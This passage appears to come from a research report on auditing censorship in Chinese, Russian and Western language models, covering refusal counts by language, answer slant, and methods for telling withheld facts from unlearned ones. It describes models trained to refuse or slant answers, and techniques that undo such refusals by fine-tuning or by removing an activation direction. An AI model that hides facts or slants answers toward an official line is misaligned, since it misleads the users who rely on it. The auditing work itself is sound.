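To see whether such a result could be due to chance, the study compares the real grouping with every other way of dividing the eight models into two groups of four. There are 70 groupings in total, so even the most extreme result would have a probability of 1 in 70, or 1.4%. Asking the eight models more questions could not lower that minimum.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian about political figures. DeepSeek, Qwen and the French model Mistral refused most in Arabic, while GPT and Claude refused more in Chinese. A single cause is unlikely to explain all of these patterns.

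Counting refusals can miss a change in how a model controls information. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested three generations of one Chinese model family and found that refusals fell from 25% to zero while the answers moved closer to the government's position. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found DeepSeek's answer more favourable to China for 99% of their questions, in both languages tested.

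Slant is harder to measure than refusal. Both results rely on a language model as judge, and Frank found that such judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as a human rater did. A wider test covered 46 models. An early version with eight questions suggested that many models treated Chinese topics differently from similar Western ones, but with 32 questions the difference remained in only a few Chinese models.

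The post-training data of these models is not public, so outsiders cannot check it for planted refusals or slanted examples. The law shows that the government intends to restrict what models say, and the audits show that some models behave accordingly, but neither shows what each company did to its models.

### Telling a withheld fact from one never learned

If a chatbot gives no account of an event, its developer may have trained it not to answer, or its training corpus may have contained too little about the event for the model to learn about it. Experiments have undone refusals with a handful of examples, but restoring omitted knowledge takes much more training.

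An auditor should first turn off web search, because a model can repeat a fact from a search result without having learned it. If the weights are published, running them directly also rules out refusals that come from a separate filter in the developer's service.

A correct and specific answer is good evidence that the model has learned the fact, even if the model rarely gives that answer. An auditor can therefore ask the question many times, rephrase it and try other languages. If a model names the victims of a censored event in English but refuses in Chinese, the names are in its weights. Frank reports that the language of a question can affect whether a model censors its answer.

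Multiple-choice questions can reveal knowledge that a model will not put into words. Suppose a model answers 15 of 20 questions about an event correctly, each with four options. The probability of doing at least that well by guessing is

Σ C(20, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(20−k) ≈ 0.000004

where k runs from 15 to 20. This looks conclusive, but badly written questions can give their answers away. If picking the longest option worked 46% of the time, as in the biology test of O'Brien and colleagues, the probability would rise to about 0.8%, which is much less convincing if the auditor is testing hundreds of events.

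A low score may reflect poor recall of obscure events rather than censorship, so the auditor needs comparison questions about uncensored events that received about as much coverage. Frank paired each sensitive Chinese topic with a similar Western one, such as the Tiananmen protests with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University. This controls for the subject but not for the amount of text, since the training data may contain far more about one event than the other.

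If the developer has also published the base model, the auditor can compare it with the chat model. A fact that only the base model states must have been learned before post-training. If neither model states it, the fact is more likely to have been missing from the pretraining corpus, although a base model can also learn to refuse from assistant-style text in that corpus.

Fine-tuning can also recover withheld answers, but the training examples must not contain the facts being tested, as in the unlearning tests of Deeb and Roger. In 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original refused. Its answers about an event show what DeepSeek-R1 had already learned only if the retraining examples did not cover that event.

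Researchers can also intervene inside a model without teaching it anything. Frank identified a direction in the activations of four models that distinguished politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones, and removed it. Three of the models then gave accurate answers about events they had previously censored, so the facts must already have been in the models. The fourth often described the wrong historical events instead. Frank attributes this to the model storing its knowledge of the events and its censorship of them in an entangled form, so that removing one damages the other. But a model that had never learned the facts could give the same false answers, so this result alone does not show which explanation is correct.

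Evidence that a model recognizes a sensitive subject should not count as evidence that it knows the facts. In Frank's tests, a simple classifier could perfectly separate sensitive from ordinary questions using a model's activations, but it could also separate questions about food from questions about technology. It even succeeded when Frank assigned the labels at random, because the activations contain far more numbers than there were questions. A stricter test on subjects absent from the classifier's training data still gave high accuracy, but for a Microsoft model as well as the Chinese ones, which suggests that a model can represent a topic as politically sensitive without censoring it.

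*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* counts as refusals some answers in which a model claimed not to know a politician. Such a claim may be accurate, or the developer may have trained the model to make it, and the answer would read the same either way. The invented biography of Liu Xiaobo is similarly ambiguous. The model may have guessed because its corpus barely mentioned him, or training may have steered it away from the real answer.

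None of these tests works well for a missing point of view. If the base model and the chat model both give only the official account of a protest, the corpus may have contained no other account, or so many copies of the official one that the others became improbable. Sampling thousands of answers might reveal another account. If it did not, the auditor would have to search the corpus, which is possible for Olmo 3 but not for models whose developers keep their training data private.
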